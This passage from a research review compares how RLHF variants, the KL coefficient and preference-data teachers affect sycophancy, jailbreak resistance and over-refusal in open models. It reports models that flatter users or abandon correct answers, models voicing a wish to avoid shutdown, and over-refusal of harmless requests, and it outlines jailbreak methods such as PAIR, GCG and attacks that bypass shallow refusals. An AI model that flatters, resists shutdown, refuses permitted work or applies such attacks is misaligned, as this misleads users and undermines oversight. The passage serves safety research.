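Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average gap in reward equals the average log-odds that judges choose the agreeing answer. This average can favor correction even when judges choose agreement more often. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where it is absurd. They then choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so correcting answers get a slightly higher reward on average.

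They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on Chatbot Arena, because that person may share the mistaken belief. They haven't tested this.

They also derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from rising. It subtracts λ from the reward of each answer that agrees with a false belief, where

λ = max( 0, β · log( m₁ / m₀ ) )

In the worked example, if agreeing scores 0.5 more than correcting, λ is 0.5 at every β and the share stays at 20%. The corrected policy is closer in KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum than any other policy that doesn't increase sycophancy. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief during training, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues leave experiments with the correction to future work.

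### Experiments that change β

Few studies vary β or the length of training and then measure safety. In one of the clearest, *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used no preference judgments and instead rewarded a model for its own confidence, measured as low entropy (little uncertainty about the next token). They chose this reward because models that have already had safety training tend to be confident when they refuse a harmful request and less certain when they comply. They trained with GRPO on 15,000 prompts and tested the results against 20 kinds of jailbreak.

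| β | Defense rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

Halving the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.005 cut successful attacks by almost three quarters. The weakest penalty tested was the safest, but it lowered scores by 5.6 points on a test of general reasoning and 3.7 on a programming test. General ability was best at β = 0.005.

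A weak penalty helped here because the reward favored refusals. Training with that reward raised the defense rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 84.3% to 99.1%. When Shen and colleagues reversed the reward so that it favored uncertainty, training instead lowered the rate from 84.3% to 72.1%.

Evidence from PPO with a learned reward model suggests the opposite. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and ran PPO with and without a KL penalty. They used GPT-4 to compare both versions and the SFT model with their own method, EPPO, which penalizes a change in the model's last layer. On harmlessness prompts, EPPO with Llama 3 8B won 69% of comparisons against the SFT model, 78% against PPO without a KL penalty and 46% against PPO with one. The win rates followed the same order for Llama 2 7B.

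These figures suggest that PPO made the model worse without the penalty and better with it. The comparison is indirect, though, and GPT-4's preferences don't measure harm. Miao and colleagues also count excessive caution as a way of exploiting the reward model, so some of the worse answers may have been too cautious rather than dangerous.

#### DPO and the meaning of β

Cherednichenko and Klypa tried several values of β on Llama 3.1 and found that changing it didn't predictably limit drift from the reference model for either DPO or SafeDPO. At β = 0.01, DPO's answers became so poor that the attack success rate no longer measured safety. With Suan, by contrast, a larger β consistently kept the model closer to its starting point.

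In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), a larger β was even associated with greater safety. The method uses DPO to train a small add-on, or patch, for an existing model. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the toxicity score from about 0.24 to 0.12, and raising it to 0.7 made little further difference. The text also became less fluent as β rose, which suggests that the model was moving further from the original. One possible reason is that β also scales each DPO update, so a larger β can produce more movement in a short run even though it allows less movement at the optimum.

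Other effects are small. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B, trained with DPO, gave confident false answers to 7.64% of about 22,000 questions at β = 0.05, 7.32% at 0.10 and 7.16% at 0.20. Loosening the penalty from β = 0.20 to 0.05 therefore raised the rate by less than half a percentage point. A developer using DPO should therefore disclose the divergence the model reached as well as β.

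#### A better reward model tolerates a weaker penalty

Ivison and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient β between 0.025 and 0.05 in their PPO runs on Tülu 2 13B. With the 13B reward model, average performance fell sharply as β shrank. With the 70B reward model, smaller values did less harm, and the best result came at a lower β than with the 13B model.

The effect of β also depended on the test. The score on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers, was highest at the smallest β, while mathematics scores dropped. The reward models had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so a policy optimized harder for their scores also did better with an AI judge. Ivison and colleagues don't report separate safety scores for these runs.

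### Experiments that change the length of training

Ivison and colleagues also continued their best PPO run for three passes over the prompts instead of one. The AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, but scores on a test of whether answers obey precise instructions, such as a minimum length, peaked after half a pass, and scores on grade-school mathematics peaked after one. No stopping point was therefore best for all three. They also tracked XSTest and ToxiGen during the run, but they discuss when scores peaked only for general abilities.

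Shen and colleagues found that as their model's defense rate approached its maximum during training, the model grew more conservative and occasionally refused harmless questions. They suggest stopping at an intermediate step or using a suitable KL penalty. A developer who chose the saved copy with the highest defense rate could miss this side effect.

The best-known study of training length is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023). It used language models to write 154 sets of test questions and found several behaviors that got worse with more RLHF. Models expressed stronger political views, for instance on gun rights and immigration, and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. Evan Hubinger, a coauthor, wrote in a forum post with the same title that most of the worrying measures rose with the number of RLHF steps.

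The tests recorded what models said about themselves, which may differ from what they would do. The results also come from Anthropic's models of the time, so they don't show that more steps would have the same effect with another reward. OLMo 3 Think 32B's safety score rose when reinforcement learning ran for longer, although that stage used verifiable rewards and so wasn't RLHF.

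## Which versions of RLHF make models more sycophantic?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so preference training teaches models to agree. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known support for this explanation. According to Yao and colleagues' summary of the paper, five leading assistants behaved sycophantically on four kinds of free-form task. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

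These findings are a reason to expect sycophancy from RLHF, but they don't show how much any particular version produces. Other audits of human preferences found that these preferences vary between data sets, and a model may be sycophantic before preference training starts. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues had found that large pretrained models already agree with a user's stated opinions, and that RLHF neither strengthened nor removed this tendency.

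### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its ChatGPT models with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

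OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. When a reward combines several scores, even a small change in their weights can affect which answer gets the highest reward.

Besides adding a reward from user ratings, the same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI suspects that each may have contributed to the sycophancy, but it doesn't report their separate effects. Completely separating the effects of even three changes would require training eight models, one for every combination. The episode makes it plausible that a reward from user ratings causes sycophancy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that reward.

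The company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the model even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. A trial with a small group of users had good results, but such trials are judged partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate agreeable answers highly, a model trained on their ratings will also tend to do well in a trial that relies on those ratings.

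### Where the habit appears in OLMo 3

Open models allow a more controlled test, because some developers publish their training data and a checkpoint after every stage of training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the conversational version of OLMo 3 7B 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which all 49 models in the study answered correctly at first. They then objected to its answers. Their 11 objections ranged from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake," and none named another answer. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model then switched to a wrong answer.

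That rate was 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after the final RLVR stage, so almost all of the rise occurred during the DPO stage.

OLMo 3's preference data for this model has three parts. In the first 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. This approach is called delta learning, and no judge compared the answers because the Allen Institute for AI assumed the larger model's would be better. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 open models. The last 10,000 pairs are conversations with several turns.

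Blank and colleagues ran DPO separately on the two large parts. The pairs judged by GPT-4.1 gave a rate of 21%. The delta-learning pairs gave 35% in the paper's main text and 38% in its detailed results, and either figure shows a larger effect than the full mixture had.

### Same prompts, different teachers

The models that write the answers are called teachers, and the model trained on those answers is the student. Blank and colleagues kept the delta-learning prompts and the SFT checkpoint and changed only the teachers. The table shows six of their teacher combinations, with figures from the detailed results. Each teacher's own rate was measured with the same test as the student's.

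| Chosen answers (teacher's own rate) | Rejected answers (teacher's own rate) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | None | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |

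Reversing the labels on the original pairs, with the same prompts and the same two teachers, reduced the rate from 38% to almost zero. But accuracy on the full set of questions fell to 39%, from 56% after SFT, partly because many of the model's answers ran past the length limit before naming an option. The model also still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a particular wrong answer.

#### Why the ratio between the teachers matters

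To predict a student's rate, Blank and colleagues use

log( s_C / s_R )

where s_C is the rate of the teacher that writes the chosen answers and s_R the rate of the one that writes the rejected answers. For the original pair this is log(13.6/0.6), or about 3.1, and with the labels reversed it is −3.1. Over 15 students trained with different teacher pairs, the log ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76).

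The predictor comes from the DPO loss. Suppose teacher C writes every chosen answer and teacher R every rejected one, and someone who knows both teachers sees the two answers without labels. The probability that y₁ is the chosen one is

p_C(y₁) · p_R(y₂) / ( p_C(y₁) · p_R(y₂) + p_C(y₂) · p_R(y₁) )

Dividing the top and bottom by the first product turns this into

σ( log( p_C(y₁) / p_R(y₁) ) − log( p_C(y₂) / p_R(y₂) ) )

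which is the Bradley-Terry formula with log( p_C / p_R ) as the reward. An answer gets a high reward if C is much more likely than R to write it, even if C seldom writes it. Perfect imitation of Qwen3-32B would give the student a rate of 13.6%. A student that learns the contrast between the teachers can go beyond both of them, as this one did.

However, the derivation covers only answers to the training prompts, and almost none of those prompts contain a user who objects to a correct answer. The experiment showed that the contrast carries over to such conversations, but the formula doesn't explain why.

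The larger teacher is often the more sycophantic one, so size could also explain the effect. In OLMo 2, however, the 7B model is more sycophantic than the 32B model, and the student's sycophancy rate was higher when the 7B model wrote the chosen answers, as the log ratio predicts. But Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, and the student's rate still doubled when Qwen3-14B wrote the chosen answers. In all ten Qwen3 combinations, the rate rose when the larger model wrote the chosen answers and fell when the smaller one did. Some other difference between large and small models may therefore account for part of the effect.

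#### The same change in Tülu 3

Unlike in OLMo 3, DPO lowered the sycophancy rate in the official Tülu 3 8B model, from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues then ran DPO on the same SFT checkpoint with the same prompts from Tülu 3's preference data, but with new answers written by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. The rate rose to 27.0%. Other training settings may have differed between the two runs, but small changes in settings usually make much less than a 20-point difference, and the increase matches the OLMo 3 result.

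### Does another loss avoid the problem?

Blank and colleagues also trained OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint on its full preference data with six other losses that contrast good and bad answers. Two of these losses are versions of anchored preference optimization (APO), a method related to DPO that controls whether the probabilities of the two answers rise or fall.

| Training on OLMo 3's preference data | Sycophantic agreement rate |
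|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| Further SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% |
| KTO | 33.6% |
| SimPO | 39.2% |
| IPO | 42.4% |
| ORPO | 44.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% |

The ranking of the contrastive losses by sycophancy means little, because ORPO's learning rate was eight times DPO's and the APO-Down model gave no readable answer in about half of its second turns. The firmer result is that every one of these losses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, including SimPO and ORPO, which have no reference model.

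SFT on the chosen answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. The rejected answers therefore seem to contribute to the rise, as the log-ratio account would suggest. None of these methods samples answers from the student during training or uses a separate reward model, so the comparison doesn't show what effect PPO would have with the same pairs.

### Pairs that look harmless

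Blank and colleagues searched the preference data for pairs that openly reward agreement, which a developer could delete, and found almost none. Only 4% of the pairs are conversations with several turns, and the user corrects the model on a matter of fact in only 11 pairs. In those 11, the chosen and rejected answers both do what the user asks and differ in quality.

They also had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each answer agreed with the user's stated or implied view. About 6% of both the chosen and the rejected answers agreed with that view. When exactly one answer accepted the user's premise, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. So the data appear to favor accuracy. This doesn't contradict Shapira and colleagues' theorem that training makes a model do more of whatever goes with high reward, because the theorem concerns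 the learned reward, not the agreement visible in the pairs.

Two automated methods did no better. The first compares the model's internal activations before and after DPO to find the direction of the shift associated with the behavior. It then ranks each pair by how closely the difference between its two answers matches that direction. In the work that introduced the method, deleting the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced another unwanted behavior by 63%, but deleting 60,000 made no difference to sycophancy.

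The second method selects pairs instead of deleting them. It instructs the model to yield to social pressure and measures how much the instruction raises the probability of the chosen answer compared with the rejected one. With OLMo 3's own training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made a student model no more sycophantic than 25,000 random pairs did.

Blank and colleagues conclude that many pairs each carry a little of the signal. The rate rose with the number of random delta-learning pairs, from 14% with 10,000 to 27% with 50,000 and 33% with 100,000. The first filter's failure is less surprising given that about 200,000 pairs remained after the deletion, and 75,000 random delta-learning pairs were enough to reach the released DPO model's rate. But a filter can also fail because it ranks the wrong pairs first, so the evidence doesn't rule out a smaller set of influential pairs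 that both methods missed.

They advise choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, which is easier when a judge selects answers from a large pool of models. A developer would have to test the teachers for sycophancy, because reading the pairs wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Three pipelines and three benchmarks

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. After every stage of training, they tested OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3, an open 3B model whose preference stage uses APO.

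Their three benchmarks cover different behaviors. SycEval presents mathematical and medical questions along with arguments for a wrong answer, ranging from a bare assertion to an invented citation. In Perez and colleagues' opinion test, users describe themselves and their views, then ask which of two positions the model supports. ELEPHANT uses a judge model to check whether the model's personal advice validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

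Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four others, and left it unchanged in one. Across all nine, the score rose by about 0.3 points on average. The SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high as the same models did after preference training, and Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes mainly from pretraining and SFT.

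### Why the two studies disagree

Both teams tested the same released checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so differences between the models can't explain the disagreement. The first two rows of the table come from Blank and colleagues, who also ran a version of their test in which the user names a wrong option. The other three rows come from Yang and colleagues.

| Test | OLMo 3, SFT | OLMo 3, DPO | Tülu 3, SFT | Tülu 3, DPO |
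|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection that names no answer | 12.5% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| Objection that names a wrong answer | 97.5% | 96.7% | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| SycEval | 60.5% | 63.8% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinions | 79.6% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | 83.9% | 87.9% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

The studies agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to give way to objections. DPO raised OLMo 3's score on all three of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, which accounts for three of the four increases they found. The studies differ mostly on the size of the increase, which was 19 points in one and 2 to 4 in the other.

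#### Objections that name an answer

Much of the gap comes from the wording of the objection. When the user names a wrong answer, OLMo 3 gives in 97.5% of the time after SFT, so DPO has almost no room to raise that rate. Every SycEval rebuttal names an answer. Half of them also appear in the prompt before the model has answered, so those test whether the model accepts a suggestion rather than whether it abandons its own answer.

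The wording of an objection matters even when the objection names no answer. After DPO, OLMo 3 gave way to one of the 11 objections of this kind 92% of the time and never gave way to another. Its average of 32% would have been quite different with another selection of objections.

In OLMo 3, DPO raised the overall sycophancy rate on SycEval by 3.3 points, but the effect differed by subject. The rate rose from 46.9% to 53.5% on mathematical questions and fell from 86.7% to 82.2% on medical ones.

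#### What counts as zero

The 92% figure measures sycophancy from zero, but 50% is a more natural starting point on the opinion test, where a model that ignored the user's views would still side with them about half the time. OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint sided with users 79.6% of the time and the final model 93.5%. The SFT checkpoint therefore had 85% of the final model's sycophancy when measured from zero, but 68% when measured from 50%. Of the 13.9-point rise after SFT, 11.7 points came during the RLVR stage rather than preference training.

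For objections that name no answer, the same calculation gives OLMo 3 an SFT share of only 40% (12.5 out of 31.6). A high share can mean that preference training did little, or that scores were already close to the test's ceiling.

Whether training appears to make a model more sycophantic also depends on which earlier checkpoint the final model is compared with. On SycEval, the pretrained OLMo 3 model scored 78.4%, the SFT model 60.5% and the final model 67.9%. Post-training as a whole lowered the score by 10.5 points, while the stages after SFT raised it by 7.4.

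#### What an average of several behaviors hides

The ELEPHANT score averages four measures, and DPO moved OLMo 3's results on them in different directions. On posts from a Reddit forum in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the share of answers that validated the writer's feelings rose from 74.0% to 87.6%. The share that accepted the writer's account of events fell from 87.7% to 70.5%, but this measure isn't part of the average. A user might reasonably call the new model kinder and more honest on these posts, or more flattering, depending on which measure matters to them.

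#### Which stage has the most sycophantic data?

Yang and colleagues offer a second argument from the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponds to siding with the user, and checked that pushing the activations along it changes how sycophantic the answers are. They then measured how strongly samples of the training data activate this direction. Per example, SFT and preference data activated it to a similar degree in two of the three pipelines, and preference data activated it more strongly in the third, OLMo 3. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four data sets that activated the direction most strongly in each pipeline were all SFT data.

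This is weaker evidence than the benchmarks. The highest-scoring data sets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consist of mathematics problems about characters such as a farmer called Mr. Johnson, which suggests that the direction also picks up features of style. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so the average is also the wrong quantity to use for it. The chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three pipelines. The volume of data doesn't determine the rate of sycophancy on its own either, because reversing the labels on a fixed set of pairs moved OLMo 3's rate by more than 37 points.

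SFT data may also carry the effects of another model's preference training, because developers often generate it with frontier models, which have usually been through RLHF. Yang and colleagues point out that their method can't detect this influence.

### Two behaviors with different histories

Yao and colleagues help explain why tests disagree, because they measured two behaviors on the same 13 checkpoints. The checkpoints came from five families of open models, including OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. One behavior is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B." Every pretrained model already deferred to such claims, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong.

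The other is abandoning an answer when the user objects without giving a reason. This was mostly absent before post-training but had appeared by the SFT stage. In Tülu 3 it was strongest after SFT and fell with DPO, while in OLMo 2 it grew with SFT, DPO and the final stage. Two teams besides Blank and colleagues have therefore found that Tülu 3's DPO stage made the model keep its answer more often.

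The share of answers that a model changes can be misleading, because a model switches to a suggested answer only if the suggestion's influence is at least as large as its original answer's lead. For example, a model switches if the lead is 1 and the influence is 2, both in log-odds. If training raises the lead to 4 and the influence to 3, the model keeps its answer, even though the suggestion now moves it more. In these families, post-training multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20. A model can therefore change fewer answers because it holds them more firmly, including the wrong ones, and not because it defers less. Greater firmness alone doesn't explain Tülu 3's improvement under DPO, which appeared even among answers that the model had held equally firmly.

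A much larger survey, Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), found signs of yielding earlier in training. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models. They gave each model a short moral story and a prewritten verdict presented as the model's own, followed by a user's disagreement. They then measured how much more often the model changed its verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark. In most lines, models already gave way before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, this difference jumped from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps, when the developers began to mix instructions into the later part of pretraining. Between the pretrained model and the released one, the difference typically rose or fell by 11 points.

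This seems to conflict with the finding that pretrained models keep their answers after a bare objection. But a model probably switches more easily when researchers wrote the original verdict, which it may never have favored, and when the opposing opinion states the alternative.

Huang and Cai also found that average scores don't show which questions a model gives way on. They listed the 20% of stories on which the released Tülu 3 70B gave way most. A list of the same length from its DPO checkpoint included 90% of these stories, and one from another model trained from the same Llama base included 50%. A random list would include 20%. Much of this pattern forms during SFT and DPO, even when the average barely changes. A model could therefore have new weak points after preference training even if its average score stays the same.

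### What the experiments varied

Comparing training stages shows when a behavior changes but can't isolate the cause, because each stage combines new data, a new objective and more training. Only Blank and colleagues varied these factors one at a time and measured sycophancy. Changing the teachers had by far the largest effect, raising the sycophancy rate from under 1% to 38% with the same prompts and loss. None of the other contrastive losses they tried gave a lower rate than DPO, and using fewer preference pairs lowered the rate gradually.

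These results suggest that sycophancy doesn't require judges who like flattery, since the delta-learning pairs in OLMo 3, which nobody judged, raised the rate most. The results don't show that human judges are harmless, because none of the experiments had people and AI models compare the same answers and then measured the sycophancy of the resulting models. None of them compared PPO with DPO or varied β on its own, either. The students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the only test was a two-turn exchange about factual questions.

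The best-supported answer is that DPO and similar losses make a model more likely to give in to users' objections when the chosen answers in its training data come from a model that gives in much more often than the one that wrote the rejected answers. It is still unknown whether the same contrast makes a model praise bad poetry or endorse a reckless plan, and OLMo 3's mixed results on personal advice are a reason not to assume that it does.

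## Does resistance to jailbreaks depend on the version?

A model can refuse every plain harmful request on a test and still comply when someone disguises the same requests. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) trained an open SFT model with DPO and tested it on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. The model complied with none of the plain requests, but under ten kinds of jailbreak it complied between 4% and 61% of the time, depending on the jailbreak.

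On HarmBench, DPO lowered compliance with plain requests from 32% to 28%, but five of the ten jailbreaks worked more often. Those increases were only 0.5 to 4 percentage points, so some may be due to chance. Even so, the large gains from PPO and DPO on plain harmful prompts are weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

### Safety in the first few tokens

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, based on a study of the base and safety-trained versions of Gemma and Llama 2. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with a refusal usually stays a refusal. If a jailbreak gets the model past that opening, the rest of the answer may be much like the base model's.

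Suppose that before safety training, a model opens with something other than a refusal 80% of the time, and in 90% of those cases it gives harmful content. Its harmful-answer rate is the product of the two, 72%. Shallow training changes only the first number, while deeper training changes both.

| | Plain request | Jailbreak that undoes the change in the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% | 72% |
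| Shallow training | 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9% | 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% |
| Deeper training | 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2% | 0.80 × 0.20 = 16% |

Xiao and colleagues' method of cutting both answers in a DPO pair to the same length concentrates training on the opening tokens, which may leave later tokens unprotected. Their test used plain AdvBench requests, so it can't show whether this happens.

Later work suggests that the depth of safety training depends on the procedure. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that introduces the training data in stages, measuring how strongly each suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. The staged model was also better at resisting attacks that bypass the opening tokens. Two developers who both report using DPO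 could therefore have models with quite different weaknesses.

*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of shallow training in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The paper measures the KL divergence between safety-trained models and the base model at each token. For two earlier safety-trained models, the divergence either stayed low or fell as the reasoning got longer, which suggests a drift back toward the base model. This evidence is less direct because KL divergence measures any change from the base model, whether or not it makes the answers safer.

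Even when training changes behavior only shallowly, the model can still have information about harm later in the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took unfinished answers, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and examined the model's internal activations at that marker. The activations distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, more clearly as the answer progressed. Activations at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. The problem may therefore be that standard training doesn't connect this information to refusals once an answer is under way.

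### Rankings that change with the attack

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports an early comparison of training methods in which people tried to provoke harmful answers from Anthropic's models, a practice known as red-teaming. Some models had only a prompt that asked for good behavior, others used a form of best-of-N sampling, and others had been through RLHF. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds showed no such trend, so the advantage of RLHF depended on model size.

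Liu and colleagues found that resistance can also depend on the attack. They trained two versions of a 7B reasoning model, one with SFT and one with reinforcement learning that used GPT-4o's scores as the reward. They then tested both versions with three automated attacks on 100 harmful requests. In PAIR and TAP, another AI model keeps revising the request, while GCG uses the target model's gradients. The table gives the share of requests for which each version resisted each attack.

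| Training | PAIR | GCG | TAP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70% | 92% | 86% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 96% | 84% | 98% | 93% |

Reinforcement learning did better against two attacks and worse against the third. The 26-point gap on PAIR is too large to come from chance in which prompts were chosen. The 8-point gap on GCG is less certain, since its standard error is about 4.6 points if we treat the two results as independent. Results also vary with the random seed. When Liu and colleagues repeated SFT with three seeds on a smaller model, the defense rate on one set of jailbreaks ranged from 79% to 87%.

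The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. SFT used 1,000 harmful prompts from one collection, while reinforcement learning used 400 from other collections, including one of jailbreaks that people had shared online. The model trained with reinforcement learning may have done better on PAIR and TAP partly because it was trained on jailbreaks.

#### Refusing the words instead of the request

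Some of this resistance comes from refusing anything that contains sensitive words. For each of 150 harmful prompts from a set of jailbreaks, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a harmless request with the same sensitive vocabulary. A model trained with GRPO resisted 98.7% of the harmful prompts but failed to help fully with 94.7% of the harmless ones.

Liu and colleagues also compared PPO and GRPO using the same reward. They tested each model on three sets of harmful prompts, two of which contain jailbreaks, with and without the chat template (the standard markers and instructions that surround a user's message). They averaged over-refusal across three sets of harmless prompts.

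| Training | Defense rate with template | Defense rate without template | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 90.2% | 77.4% | 48.7% |
| PPO | 98.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| GRPO | 99.9% | 93.4% | 74.3% |

PPO and GRPO are less than 2 points apart with the template and more than 12 points apart without it. PPO apparently taught the model, in part, to refuse harmful requests that arrive in the usual format. But GRPO isn't always less sensitive to formatting. On a 14B model, GRPO lost 11.7 points without the template and SFT lost only 7.6, whereas at 7B SFT lost more than GRPO.

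### More data or more varied data?

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a developer needs to cover many kinds of attack in training. The researchers combined 2,949 harmful requests with about 20 attack styles to make 61,830 prompts. They ran DPO on four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models that had already been through preference training, using each model's own unsafe answers as the rejected answers and safe answers from two other models as the chosen ones. They tested the resulting models on topics and attack styles left out of training.

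DPO lowered the attack success rate by 10 to 30 points. For three of the four models, most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, while the 7B Qwen model kept improving with more data. The researchers also varied the number of topics from one to six and the number of attack styles from one to twelve. More variety sometimes helped, but not significantly, and the amount of data had a stronger effect.

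This doesn't show that a model trained on one attack style will resist every new one. Different variants of one family of attacks appear in the training and test sets, so some of the "unseen" styles may have been fairly familiar. The starting models had also already received safety training, so a little extra DPO may have strengthened defenses they had learned from more varied data.

The choice of model family mattered more than model size. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report that the 8B Llama model became safer than the 72B Qwen model after training on 1,000 pairs. The Llama models were also more likely to refuse harmless requests. With about 4,000 pairs, the 70B Llama model refused more than 20% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench. With 50,000 examples, the 8B Llama model refused 35%, and 70% on a harder set, while the 72B Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable. The larger training sets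 included data from other sources, so the amount of data may not be the only cause of the extra refusals.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing harmless requests into the safety data. Liu and colleagues' results support the opposite advice for developers who care about over-refusal. They added harmless requests with sensitive vocabulary to the training data and made no other change:

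| Training | Defense rate, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 90.2% → 85.9% | 48.7% → 28.0% |
| GRPO | 99.9% → 98.4% | 74.3% → 28.7% |

With GRPO, the harmless examples cut over-refusal by more than 45 points but weakened defense by 1.5 points. They also increased the loss caused by removing the chat template, from 6.5 to 12.9 points. Liu and colleagues reduced this loss to 3.6 points by also training the model to give the same safe answers when it couldn't use the template.

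### How much protection survives further training?

Companies often fine-tune an open model for their own purposes, which can weaken its defenses even if the new data are harmless. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, measured this effect for DPO and three kinds of representation steering, which alters a model's internal activations as it generates text instead of changing its weights. They used the same number of examples from SafeRLHF for each method, then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca's ordinary instructions and repeated the tests.

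The table gives attack success rates for two jailbreaks, averaged over three models. Flow was the most effective of the three steering methods, and the other two had almost no effect.

| Method | AIM, before → after fine-tuning | Refusal suppression, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No added safety method | 41% → 74% | 29% → 39% |
| DPO | 3% → 44% | 2% → 15% |
| Flow | 31% → 60% | 20% → 36% |

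DPO was the most robust method at every point, and most of the protection it added survived harmless fine-tuning. The fine-tuning did raise the success rate of AIM against the DPO models from 3% to 44%, slightly above the 41% at which the original models started. But it weakened the protection that all the models already had, so the original models became easier to jailbreak too. DPO's advantage over them shrank from 38 points to 30 on AIM and from 27 to 25 on refusal suppression.

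The experiment compares DPO with alternatives to RLHF, so it doesn't show whether PPO would have lasted longer. It does give some support to the finding about data volume, because DPO made a 1.5B model more robust as the number of pairs grew. DPO did better with pairs filtered for a clear contrast. Guan and colleagues also found that training with DPO on one kind of harm, such as cybercrime, often improved safety in general, which may help explain why adding topics made little difference in Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' results.

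### A safer prompt for the reference model

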